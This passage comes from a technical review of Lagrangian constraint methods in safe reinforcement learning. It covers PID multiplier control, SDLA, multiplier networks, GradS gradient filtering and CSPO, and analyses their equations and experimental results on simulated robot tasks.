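where the dots are rates of change over training. The matrix $A$ supplies the damping, and it comes from the curvature of the cost and the reward. If $A$ is positive definite, the oscillations die out and the system converges to a solution that meets the limit. In the car example both functions are straight lines, so $A$ is zero. The curvature of a neural-network policy can have either sign, so nothing guarantees enough damping there.

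### Proportional, integral and derivative control

A control engineer would call the usual multiplier update *integral control*, because it responds only to accumulated error. In the table, the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost, a phase shift of 90 degrees that is typical of badly tuned integral controllers. The 2020 researchers found the same shift when they trained a simulated four-legged robot on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200. They replaced the update with a PID controller, which adds proportional and derivative terms:

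$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, kept from falling below zero, and $\partial$ is the recent increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method, with $K_I$ as its dual step size.

The proportional term penalises a violation as soon as it occurs and drops to zero when the violation ends. It adds $K_P \nabla J_c \nabla J_c^\top$ to the damping matrix, so it can increase damping but never reduce it. For the one-parameter car, $K_P = 0.4$ is just enough to stop the oscillation. The cost peaks at 11.8 instead of 15, then settles at 10 without falling below it.

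The derivative term responds to a rising cost even if the car is still within its limit. With $K_D = 1$ and no proportional term, the car's cost would initially rise half as fast. The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once the cost is steady at its limit, and keeping it there usually requires a positive multiplier.

Real cost estimates are noisy, so the researchers smoothed the two new terms. The proportional term used a moving average over roughly 20 rounds, and the derivative term compared costs 15 rounds apart. This smoothing brings back some of the delay the terms are meant to remove.

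With the ordinary update, costs oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks. The researchers then varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude on four tasks, with $K_P$ set to 0 (no proportional term), 0.25 or 1, and four training runs per setting. On a task where the four-legged robot walks to a goal among hazards, raising $K_I$ alone made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but also reduced the return. Adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when $K_I$ was below 0.1.

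In all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button-pressing task. The researchers tuned the gains by hand. The paper gives nearly all of these results as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

### A large multiplier slows reward learning

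The loss of return at high $K_I$ has to do with how the policy update divides its effort. A large multiplier makes the whole Lagrangian gradient large, which can destabilise the policy, so the researchers divided the gradient by $1 + \lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla_\theta J_r - \lambda \nabla_\theta J_c\big).$$

The coefficients on reward and cost now sum to 1 in absolute value. The reward gradient's coefficient is one half at $\lambda = 1$ and one tenth at $\lambda = 9$. The update keeps the same direction as before, but the step no longer grows to offset a large multiplier, so the policy learns little from the reward while the multiplier is high.

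On the button-pressing task, the researchers compared $K_I = 0.1$ with $K_I = 0.001$. At the higher value, the cost's share, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, repeatedly jumped between its extremes, so the policy learned almost entirely from the reward in some rounds and almost entirely from the cost in others. Costs responded quickly, but the long-run return was lower. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. The ordinary Lagrangian baselines also divided by $1+\lambda$, so the experiments don't show how much the division helps or hurts.

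*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the policy's learning rate instead. If $L_r$ and $L_c$ bound how quickly the reward and cost gradients can change, the corresponding bound for the Lagrangian is $L = L_r + \lambda L_c$. This bound grows with the multiplier, so a learning rate that works at a small multiplier may be too high at a large one. Chen and colleagues derive two bounds on the error left after each policy update. Minimising the first gives a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, and minimising the second gives one proportional to $1/L^2$. When $L_r = L_c$, the first learning rate is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda)$.

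In a motivating test on a simulated car, Chen and colleagues held the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and compared learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006 over five runs each. The higher rate did better at $\lambda = 1$, where the lower one failed to meet the cost limit, but the lower rate did better at $\lambda = 5$. They report that adaptive rates matched or beat constant ones and made training more stable across four environments and two training algorithms. Their derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which isn't true for neural networks.

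The two approaches may also differ in practice. If Adam trains the policy, it largely cancels slow changes in the gradient's overall size, including division by $1+\lambda$, but not changes in the learning rate.

### Automatic updates against a fixed multiplier

If the right multiplier were known in advance, a designer could fix it and avoid the oscillation. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works, using PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks, a small robot moves around a plane and has to avoid certain areas or objects, and in the other four, a simulated walker runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value and 35 million time steps per run.

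Both return and cost fell as the multiplier rose, except for small stretches on two tasks where the return increased. The researchers suspect smoothing and differences between seeds caused those exceptions. The multiplier at which the cost crossed its limit varied widely between tasks, and results at the same multiplier varied widely between seeds.

They also plotted return against cost. For the one-legged Hopper, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. Paternain and colleagues showed that the best achievable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so its curve can't get steeper as the limit loosens. The Hopper curve therefore shows the trade-offs PPO found, with some noise, and better ones probably exist.

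For two cost limits per task, the researchers then read off the multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve met the limit. They trained ten new policies with that value and compared them with two automatic methods, ordinary gradient ascent on the multiplier and a PID controller without its derivative term. The following tally covers the 16 combinations of task and limit, using averages over the last 5% of training.

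| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| Proportional-integral | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining combination, no method met the limit. Some misses were tiny, such as an average cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25, while others were large.

The supposedly optimal fixed multiplier had the worst return within the limit. On the four-legged Ant with a limit of 25, it had an average cost of 0.5 and an average return of −2,602, while gradient ascent had a return of 3,387 at a cost of 27.8. A value that is right on a smoothed average can be wrong for an individual run, and a fixed multiplier can't correct the error. On Walker2d with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds was 319 with the fixed multiplier and 59 with gradient ascent. The feedback from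 gradient ascent is therefore useful, although it also causes the oscillation.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update method is consistently best, and that the ranking depends on the task and on how restrictive the limit is. But we can learn little about PID control in general from their results, because they tested only one setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001. At that setting, a violation of 10 adds 0.001 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which is far too little to damp oscillations. Even if the violation lasted for all 1,750 updates, the integral term would grow by only 1.75. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier version of the study for the claim that PID control frequently fails to beat gradient ascent, but results from such a weak controller are poor evidence for that claim.

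By contrast, on HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person visual tasks at three difficulty levels, the PID method earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings. Its average cost was within budget in nine of them, compared with three for PPO-Lagrangian. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reprints these scores from the benchmark's archived results.

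Averages from the end of training also hide oscillation, as in the one-parameter car example. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian finished the Ant task with an average cost of 22.5, under its limit of 25. When they reran it and logged the cost at every update, the cost was over the limit in 38.7% of updates.

### Replacing the running sum

Yu and colleagues first consider solving for the multiplier exactly instead of taking small steps. For a fixed policy with cost $c$ and limit $d$, the multiplier should minimise $\lambda(d - c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. If the designer caps the multiplier at 10, the exact solution is 0 when the cost is under the limit and 10 when it is over. A cost hovering around the limit would make the multiplier jump between 0 and 10, which engineers call bang-bang control. Small gradient steps avoid these jumps but introduce the delay.

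Their method, SDLA, adds a quadratic term and a second cost estimate, so that the exact answer changes smoothly. Between zero and the cap, the multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = b\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big),$$

where $b$ sets the strength of the response and $m(\lambda)$ is an average cost that gives more weight to trips with a high reward after penalties. Roughly speaking, these are the trips that the next policy update will make more common, so $m$ gives some indication of where the cost is heading. If all trips had the same cost, $m$ would equal $c$. With the default $b = 0.1$ and a limit of 25, the penalty would then start at a cost of 12.5 and reach 2.5 at the limit.

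The program recomputes this multiplier from each new batch of trips and keeps no running sum. Yu and colleagues logged complete training runs on two tasks with a limit of 25.

| Task and method | Updates over the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in multiplier per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
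| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update, yet the cost exceeded its limit far less often. A steady multiplier may be responding too late, so steadiness is not a sign of good control.

Starting the penalty early explains part of the improvement. On Ant, a variant whose penalty started near the cost limit exceeded the limit in 52.9% of updates, while one whose penalty always started near half the limit exceeded it in 24.8%. The rate fell further, to 6.7%, when the penalty responded to the current cost.

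Without the running sum, nothing pushes the cost all the way to its limit. SDLA can keep penalising a policy whose cost is already below the limit, which violates complementary slackness. Its proof of exact optimality needs a value of $b$ that depends on the unknown optimal multiplier, and its convergence proof covers only policies stored as tables. On Ant, the unused slack barely reduced the return, which was 3,200 at an average cost of 19.7, compared with 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian.

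On HASARD, SDLA was the only method that stayed within budget in all 18 settings, but its five new runs were compared with archived ones. In one setting, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5, while the PID method earned 9.0 and unconstrained PPO earned 9.7. Better control of a penalty shouldn't normally let a constrained agent earn twice as much reward as an unconstrained one, so the new runs may differ from the archived ones in other ways.

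### One multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same price everywhere, including in places where the car is in no danger. The *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* researchers instead impose a constraint in every state and train a neural network $\lambda_w(x)$ to output a multiplier for each state $x$. This makes the delay harder to contain. When gradient ascent responds to a violation at $x$, it changes the network's parameters $w$, and the multiplier at another state $x'$ changes by approximately

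$$\alpha \,(\text{violation at } x)\; \nabla_w \lambda_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w \lambda_w(x'),$$

where $\alpha$ is the network's learning rate. An overshoot next to an obstacle can therefore raise the penalty in safe states nearby. Once the policy changes and visits different states, new updates can also erase penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

The researchers added a quadratic penalty, which replaces the effective coefficient $\lambda$ with $\max(0, \lambda + \rho F)$, where $F$ is the current violation in that state and $\rho$ is a penalty factor. The penalty acts immediately, much like the proportional term in PID control. (Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO adds a correction during violations for the same reason.) The researchers also trained the network by regression, so that its output at each state approaches $\max(0, \lambda + \rho F)$, instead of updating its parameters along the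 violation gradient.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each and used soft actor-critic (SAC), a training algorithm that reuses stored experience. In the learning curves, a multiplier network with ordinary gradient ascent fluctuated severely, and the new method was much more stable. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but used gradient ascent oscillated more than the full method, so the immediate penalty wasn't enough by itself. The paper shows these comparisons only as figures. Its convergence proof assumes that return is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that the networks represent their targets exactly.

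### What a second multiplier adds

All of these experiments had a single cost signal, so they cannot show how multipliers for different costs interact. Even the multiplier network only assigns different multipliers to the same kind of cost in different states, and those multipliers affect each other through shared parameters as well as through the policy. Some arithmetic shows why the results may not carry over to several constraints.

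Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ extends naturally to several constraints as dividing by $1 + \sum_i \lambda_i$. With two multipliers of 1, the reward gradient and each constraint gradient get a third of the total weight. If the first multiplier overshoots to 9, the reward's share and the second constraint's share both fall to an eleventh, although the second multiplier hasn't changed. If the second constraint is being violated, its cost then falls more slowly and its multiplier has longer to build up, so an overshoot in one multiplier could cause an overshoot in the other.

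The directions of the gradients matter too. Suppose the designer of the one-parameter car enters the same collision limit twice. Both multipliers accumulate the same violation, which has the effect of doubling the dual step size. The cycle shortens from 31 rounds to 22, and the cost swings by 3.5 instead of 5. If two costs instead have opposite gradients of equal length and both multipliers are 9, the penalty gradients cancel. The penalties then don't affect the update's direction, but they still reduce the reward's coefficient to 1/19.

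## GradS: dropping gradients that conflict or repeat each other

Two penalties can therefore reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the angle between their gradients. Gradient Shaping, or GradS, tries to prevent both by omitting some gradients from each update. Yao and colleagues released the method in December 2023 and published the final version in 2024 at the conference Learning for Dynamics and Control. They compared it with three simpler rules on the same tasks, so the paper is an early direct comparison of constraint weights.

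The GradS paper argues that redundant constraints make an agent too cautious, because training overestimates how much the agent has to do to stay safe. Conflicting constraints trap the policy in a local optimum near its starting point, because strong opposing penalties dominate the update when the policy moves away.

### Four rules for the weights

All four rules update every multiplier in the usual way. They differ in the policy update that follows, according to the paper's project page (Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, 2024).

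Uniform weighting gives every constraint a weight of 1. Random selection draws one of the $N$ constraints with equal probability and gives it a weight of 1 and the others zero. Yao and colleagues took random selection from CRPO, a 2021 method by Xu, Liang and Lan, but they had to turn it into a Lagrangian method first, so their results don't apply to the original.

Worst-first selection (Min-Max) puts a weight of 1 on the constraint with the largest violation and zero on the rest. It compares violations in raw units. If the car has three collisions against a limit of 1 and 13 lane departures against a limit of 10, the violations are 2 and 3, so the rule penalises only lane departures, even though collisions are at three times their limit.

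GradS also penalises only one constraint per update, but it filters the constraints before it draws one.

### How GradS chooses a gradient

At each policy update, the program does the following:

1. It puts the constraints in random order.
2. It starts a candidate set with the penalty gradient $\lambda_i \nabla_\theta J_{c_i}$ of the first constraint.
3. It goes through the remaining constraints in order and computes the cosine similarity between each one's cost gradient and those already in the set. A constraint joins the set only if every similarity lies strictly between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$, the thresholds for conflict and redundancy.
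4. It draws one gradient from the set, with equal probabilities.
5. It multiplies that gradient by $K/N$, where $K$ is the size of the set (the paper writes $|\mathcal{G}|$), and uses the result as the entire penalty for this update.

When the toy car from the first section is slow, lane keeping always passes the filter. The constraints on collisions and low speed are redundant, so only the one that comes first in the random order passes. The filtered set therefore always has two constraints, and the program applies one of them with a weight of 2/3. When the car is fast, every pair of constraints is either conflicting or redundant, so only the first constraint in the random order passes, and it gets a weight of 1/3. If no pair crosses a threshold, $K$ equals $N$ and GradS is identical to random selection.

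The order matters because a gradient that fails the filter can't exclude any others. Suppose three gradients lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and $\kappa$ is 0.8. The middle gradient is redundant with both others, but they aren't redundant with each other. The middle one stays only if it comes first, which happens a third of the time, while each outer one stays two thirds of the time. So a constraint that overlaps with many others gets less of a penalty, even if it's the one the agent is breaking, because the filter uses only the directions of the cost gradients, not violations or multipliers.

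Yao and colleagues say they include the factor $K/N$ for stability. It also shrinks the penalty whenever the filter removes a gradient, which makes GradS harder to compare with the other rules.

### How much of each penalty remains

Constraint $i$ can affect the policy only if it gets through the filter. If the set then has $K$ members, the program draws constraint $i$ with probability $1/K$ and gives it a weight of $K/N$. The set's size cancels, which leaves

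$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \frac{\Pr(i \text{ is kept})}{N}.$$

| Rule | Weights in one update | Expected weight of constraint $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 for every constraint | $1$ |
| Random selection | 1 for one constraint, 0 for the others | $1/N$ |
| Worst-first | 1 for the largest violation, 0 for the others | depends on the violations |
| GradS | $K/N$ for one constraint from the set, 0 for the others | $\Pr(i \text{ is kept})/N$ |

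A constraint always stays if it comes first in the random order, so it stays with probability at least $1/N$. Its expected weight under GradS is therefore between $1/N^2$ and $1/N$. With three constraints, that is between a ninth and a third of its weight under uniform weighting.

Switching from uniform weighting to GradS therefore changes three things at once. GradS can shift priority from one constraint to another, it makes the total penalty several times smaller for the same multipliers, and it adds noise by penalising a different constraint each time. A fixed weight acts like a change in the dual step size, so much of the difference between the two methods could come from penalties building up more slowly under GradS.

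Uniform weights of $1/N$ would separate these effects, because they give each constraint the same expected weight as random selection does, without the noise. Dividing the dual step size and the starting multipliers by $N$ gives the same result. Averaging the constraint gradients uses these weights, but the uniform rule in Yao and colleagues' main comparison sums the gradients, giving each a weight of 1.

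With only two constraints, GradS can't change their priorities. If the two are neither conflicting nor redundant, both enter the set and the program applies one at random with a weight of 1. If they are conflicting or redundant, the only candidate is whichever came first, and it gets a weight of 1/2. Each constraint is equally likely to come first, so GradS amounts to random selection with the penalty halved at some policies. It also amounts to random selection with three constraints when every pair is conflicting or redundant, as for the fast car, but the penalty is then cut to a third.

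### The experiments

Yao and colleagues trained simulated robots on two benchmarks. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, a car and a drone earn reward for following a circular path. In Safety-Gymnasium, a point robot and a car earn reward for reaching a goal. The original tasks have one cost each, so the researchers defined three costs: one for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, one for going too fast and one for going too slowly. Each cost is either 0 or 1 at each step. The v2 tasks use the first two costs, which the researchers expected to be redundant because fast robots also crash more. The v3 tasks add the low-speed cost, which they expected to conflict with the high-speed one.

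On the circle tasks, they combined each rule with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, which learn from fresh data, and of SAC and DDPG, which reuse stored experience. On the goal tasks, they used only PPO. Each result is an average over 20 episodes and five random seeds. To score safety, they divided each cost by its limit and reported the largest ratio, so a score of 1 or less means the agent met every limit.

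The table gives the reward and then the worst normalised cost, averaged over the four algorithms.

| Task | GradS | Uniform | Random selection | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle v2 | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car-Circle v2 | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone-Circle v2 | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball-Circle v3 | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
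| Car-Circle v3 | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
| Drone-Circle v3 | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match them. For worst-first selection on Ball-Circle v2, the printed average reward is 200.61, but the four results average 250.61. For random selection on Ball-Circle v3, the printed average is 503.8, but the results average 696.3. Two pairs of individual rewards also look like copying errors, since the rewards in each pair have identical standard deviations and differ only by a leading digit (146.39 and 46.39) or a sign (2.22 and −2.22). The large gaps on the three-constraint circle tasks don't depend on those entries.

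GradS earned more reward than uniform weighting in 27 of the paper's 28 combinations of task and algorithm. It met the safety limits more often only when there were three constraints, in 9 of 14 combinations compared with 1 for uniform weighting. With two constraints, it met them in 6 of 14, compared with 7 for uniform weighting.

### What went wrong with equal weights

With two constraints, the results for uniform weighting depended on the task. On Ball-Circle v2, it did about as well as GradS, since the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. On Car-Circle v2, its high average cost came from SAC, which had a cost of 5.57 with a standard deviation of 12.24. The other three algorithms had costs between 0.61 and 1.03.

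The Drone-Circle v2 result fits the claim of excessive caution better. Uniform weighting kept costs well inside the limits but earned 37% less reward than GradS. If training had converged to a KKT point, the multipliers for limits with that much slack would have been zero, and the cost penalties would not have restricted the policy. Either the multipliers were still too high or the policy was in a poor local optimum. Training therefore failed to reach the solution in time, and the constrained problem itself need not have been harder.

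With two constraints, uniform weighting loses more reward on the goal tasks. On Car-Goal v2, it had a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 1.12, compared with 30.6 and 1.11 for GradS. But random selection did at least as well as GradS there, with a reward of 31.4 and a cost of 1.03, so the filter wasn't necessary.

With three constraints, uniform weighting had lower reward and higher cost than GradS on every circle task, so a different trade-off between reward and safety wouldn't explain the gap. Uniform weighting never stayed within the limits on these tasks with any of the four algorithms, although three of its misses on Ball-Circle v3 were by less than a tenth of the limit. A reward of 22 at a cost of 2.94 on Car-Circle v3 would be consistent with a car that barely moves and therefore breaks the minimum-speed limit.

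That possibility makes it hard to attribute the failure to conflicting gradients alone. The v3 tasks also add a low-speed limit, which a stationary car breaks, whereas in v2 it meets both limits even though it may score badly. Uniform weighting could fail in v3 because it tends to produce slow policies, which the third constraint makes unsafe. The researchers describe the constraints in these tasks as "likely" redundant or conflicting based on intuition, and their main results don't include measured similarities between the gradients.

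The smaller total penalty probably isn't the whole explanation either. Worst-first selection uses one gradient with a weight of 1, so its weights have the same total as those of random selection, yet it earned a reward of 5 on Car-Circle v3, while random selection earned 213. Yao and colleagues argue that random selection keeps perturbing the policy, which helps it leave local optima, while worst-first selection lacks this random exploration and stays trapped. Random selection earned more reward than GradS in 24 of the 28 combinations, but it met the limits in only 3, so much of that reward came from breaking them.

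The paper's explanation for random selection's high costs is less convincing. According to the paper, if one kind of constraint outnumbers the others, random selection mostly picks that kind and may neglect the rest, and GradS reduces this risk by removing redundant gradients. But the v2 tasks have only two constraints, one of each kind, and both rules pick each of them half the time. Random selection still had an average cost of 2.21 on Drone-Circle v2, compared with 0.92 for GradS. By the paper's formulas, the two rules differ only in that GradS sometimes halves the penalty, which would normally allow more cost. Smaller jumps in the penalty may have reduced oscillation, or the implementations may differ in ways the formulas don't show.

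### Adding near-copies of a constraint

In a further test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind added constraints with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions to a three-cost circle task (Ball-Circle in the paper, Car-Circle on the project page). They averaged ten trajectories for each of five seeds. Agents struggled to learn safe policies with uniform weighting or worst-first selection, and with random selection they learned high-reward policies that broke the limits. The researchers describe GradS's performance as almost unchanged between 4 and 16 constraints.

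The added constraints resemble the existing ones by design, so the test shows how the rules handle repetition rather than 16 different requirements. Uniform weighting overcounts repeated constraints, because five similar speed limits with similar multipliers push about five times as hard as one. GradS reduces the penalty instead. If exactly one member of each group of near-copies passes the filter, the group's total expected weight is $1/N$, which falls to a quarter of its value as $N$ goes from 4 to 16. If performance hardly changed, the multipliers presumably had enough time to compensate.

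GradS can protect a minority constraint, but not always. Suppose an agent has three nearly identical upper speed limits and one boundary limit, and the boundary gradient is perpendicular to the speed gradients. GradS always keeps the boundary limit and one of the speed limits. The boundary limit then has an expected weight of 1/4 and the three speed limits share another 1/4, so speed no longer gets extra weight from being repeated.

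If the boundary limit is replaced with a lower speed limit that conflicts with the three upper limits, GradS keeps only the first constraint in the random order. The lower limit then has an expected weight of 1/16, and the upper limits have 3/16 between them. This 1 to 3 ratio is the same as under uniform weighting, so here the filter only makes all the penalties smaller.

The filter also adds computation. It needs a separate gradient for every constraint and may have to compare every pair, which takes 6 comparisons for 4 constraints and 120 for 16. Yao and colleagues name the extra computation as the method's limitation.

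### What the convergence bound guarantees

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the gradient that GradS returns. They assume that every cost gradient has a length of at most $G$ and that a constant $L$ limits the curvature of the costs. The theorem considers only the cost part of the update and leaves out the reward. Write $\bar g_t$ for the gradient returned at update $t$, and $N_R$ and $N_C$ for the numbers of constraints removed as redundant and as conflicting. After $T$ updates with learning rate $\eta$,

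$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \bar g_t \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{J_c(\theta_0) - J_c^\star}{T\eta} + G^2\big(\mathbb{E}[N_R] + \mathbb{E}[N_C]\big) + \frac{\eta\, G^2 L}{2},$$

where the expectations average over the updates and the first numerator is the gap between the starting cost and the lowest possible cost.

Longer training shrinks the first term, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the last. Neither affects the middle term, which stays positive while the filter keeps removing constraints. The researchers call the last two terms "noise ball" terms, meaning that GradS may settle near a point with zero gradient instead of at one. They present this as an advantage because it could keep the policy out of poor local optima. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on the gradient's length, so it can't show that the remaining movement leads to a better policy.

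The middle term also makes the bound uninformative in the cases GradS was designed for. GradS returns a single cost gradient multiplied by at most 1, so its squared length cannot exceed $G^2$, ignoring the multipliers, which don't appear in the formula. If the filter removes an average of one constraint per update, the right-hand side is at least $G^2$, so the bound is no tighter than the one that follows directly from the theorem's assumption. This happens if two constraints remain redundant throughout training. For the fast car, the filter removes two constraints per update and the bound is above $2G^2$.

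The limits $d_i$ don't appear in the bound either. A small cost gradient means that the cost is nearly flat at the current policy, which can happen even when the cost is far above its limit. The paper also assumes Slater's condition to keep the multipliers bounded, but its version only requires that some policy meet the limits. The usual condition requires a policy whose costs are strictly below the limits, and without that the multipliers may not be bounded.

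The expected weights are never zero, so no constraint drops out permanently. At a KKT point, each multiplier can rise until its product with the expected weight equals the coefficient that the KKT conditions require. The average policy update is then zero, but individual updates generally aren't, because each one combines the whole reward gradient with the gradient of a single constraint. The policy therefore keeps moving around the solution unless the learning rate falls.

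### Dropping the gradient of a broken limit

GradS may drop a constraint's gradient while the agent is exceeding that constraint's limit. Suppose both costs are over their limits, both multipliers are 1, and the reward is left out. The gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.5)$ from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of about −0.71, so they conflict if $\sigma$ is 0.7.

In half of the updates, GradS penalises only the steep cost, with a weight of 1/2. To first order, the steep cost falls by $8\eta$ and the flat cost rises by $\eta$. In the other half, the flat cost falls by $0.25\eta$ and the steep cost rises by $\eta$. On average, the steep cost falls by $3.5\eta$ per update and the flat cost rises by $0.375\eta$. Under uniform weighting, the steep cost fell by $14\eta$ and the flat cost rose by $1.5\eta$, four times as much in each case. GradS removes the conflict from each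 update, but over many updates the policy drifts in the same direction as under uniform weighting, and the flat cost still stops rising only after its multiplier has grown relative to the steep cost's.

A conflict with an inactive constraint is more harmful. Suppose the fast car is breaking only its collision limit, with a multiplier of 0.6, and the multipliers for lane keeping and low speed are zero. Under uniform weighting, those two constraints would have no effect on the update. The GradS filter compares the cost gradients without their multipliers, so the two inactive constraints can still displace the collision penalty. Two out of three updates then carry no penalty, and the other carries a third of the collision penalty, so the average coefficient on collisions is about 0.07.

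The multiplier would have to reach 5.4 to bring that average back up to 0.6. In the first section's example, a violation of two collisions raised the multiplier by 0.1 per round, so this would take another 48 rounds with the car over its limit. If the program caps the multiplier below 5.4, the average can't get back to 0.6. A designer could avoid this by leaving constraints with zero multipliers out of both the filter and the count $N$.

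The experiments suggest that GradS doesn't usually neglect a constraint permanently. The safety score is the worst of the normalised costs, so the average of 0.72 on Car-Circle v3 makes it unlikely that the agent ignored a constraint. Some individual results were much less certain, such as a cost of 1.18 with a standard deviation of 1.22 for SAC on the same task. However, the scores describe trained policies, so they may not reflect a delay like the car's 48 rounds, which would mainly cause violations during training.

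The filter also doesn't compare the cost gradients with the reward gradient. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) classifies GradS as a method that modifies gradients to handle conflicts between constraints, and distinguishes it from PCRPO, which handles conflicts between reward and safety.

An agent that is breaking several limits at once could instead use the gradients of all those limits to get back within them. SDAC, a 2023 method, does this by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that includes every constraint gradient. Yao and colleagues object that SDAC works only with algorithms based on TRPO, whereas GradS works with all four algorithms they tested.

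## CSPO: weights set by how steep each cost is

GradS compares only the directions of cost gradients, whereas Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) uses only their lengths. Belouadah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published CSPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. When an agent breaks a limit, CSPO adds a penalty on top of the multiplier. This penalty is stronger when the cost is flat, because the policy has to move a long way to get back within the limit, and weaker when the cost is steep, because a small move is enough and a strong push could overshoot.

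### The shortest step back to a limit

Take a single cost with gradient $g$, and let $\Delta = J_c - d$ be the amount by which it exceeds its limit. A small parameter step $s$ changes the cost by about $g \cdot s$. The shortest step that removes the violation therefore solves

$$\min_s \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta + g \cdot s = 0.$$

Any part of $s$ perpendicular to $g$ adds length without changing the cost, so the best step points straight against the gradient: $s = -t g$ for some $t$. This lowers the cost by $t \lVert g \rVert^2$, which has to equal $\Delta$. So

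$$s^\star = -\frac{\Delta}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g, \qquad \lVert s^\star \rVert = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The length of this step is the distance to the limit if the cost keeps its current slope. Because gradient estimates are noisy, Belouadah and colleagues aim to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With a violation of 6 and a gradient of length 3, the distance is 2. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the step has length 0.6 and reduces the violation by 1.8.

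### Turning the step into a penalty

CSPO doesn't take this step directly. It adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\omega\,[\Delta(\theta)]_+^2, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $[\Delta]_+$ equals $\Delta$ during a violation and zero otherwise, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The program computes $\omega$ at the start of each round and holds it fixed until the next. The gradient of the penalty is $\alpha\omega[\Delta]_+\,g$, so a step against it is the step derived above. The policy update becomes

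$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\Big(\nabla_\theta J_r - \big(\lambda + \alpha\,\omega\,[\Delta]_+\big)\, g\Big).$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the effective coefficient, which amounts to a constraint weight of $1 + \alpha\omega[\Delta]_+/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is positive. This weight is never below 1, so CSPO can strengthen a penalty but can't weaken one. The multiplier keeps its usual update and stays constant within a round, while the program re-estimates $\Delta$ from each minibatch, so the correction fades as the policy recovers.

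To first order, the correction by itself changes the cost by $-\eta\alpha\Delta$. This change doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the correction reduces the violation by the same fraction whether the cost is steep or flat. The cost's units also cancel, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible.

In practice, a round doesn't remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation. The program takes up to about 390 steps per round with a learning rate of 0.0003, so with plain gradient steps, $\alpha = 0.85$ would remove a little under 10% of the violation per round. Adam, which the paper suggests as an optimiser, largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so $\omega$ mainly changes the balance between reward and cost when Adam is used.

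The printed pseudocode for $\omega$ also omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the gradient, although the penalty includes it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this would make $\omega$ 10,000 times too large unless the code or the bounds on the weight correct for it.

### Why the solutions stay the same

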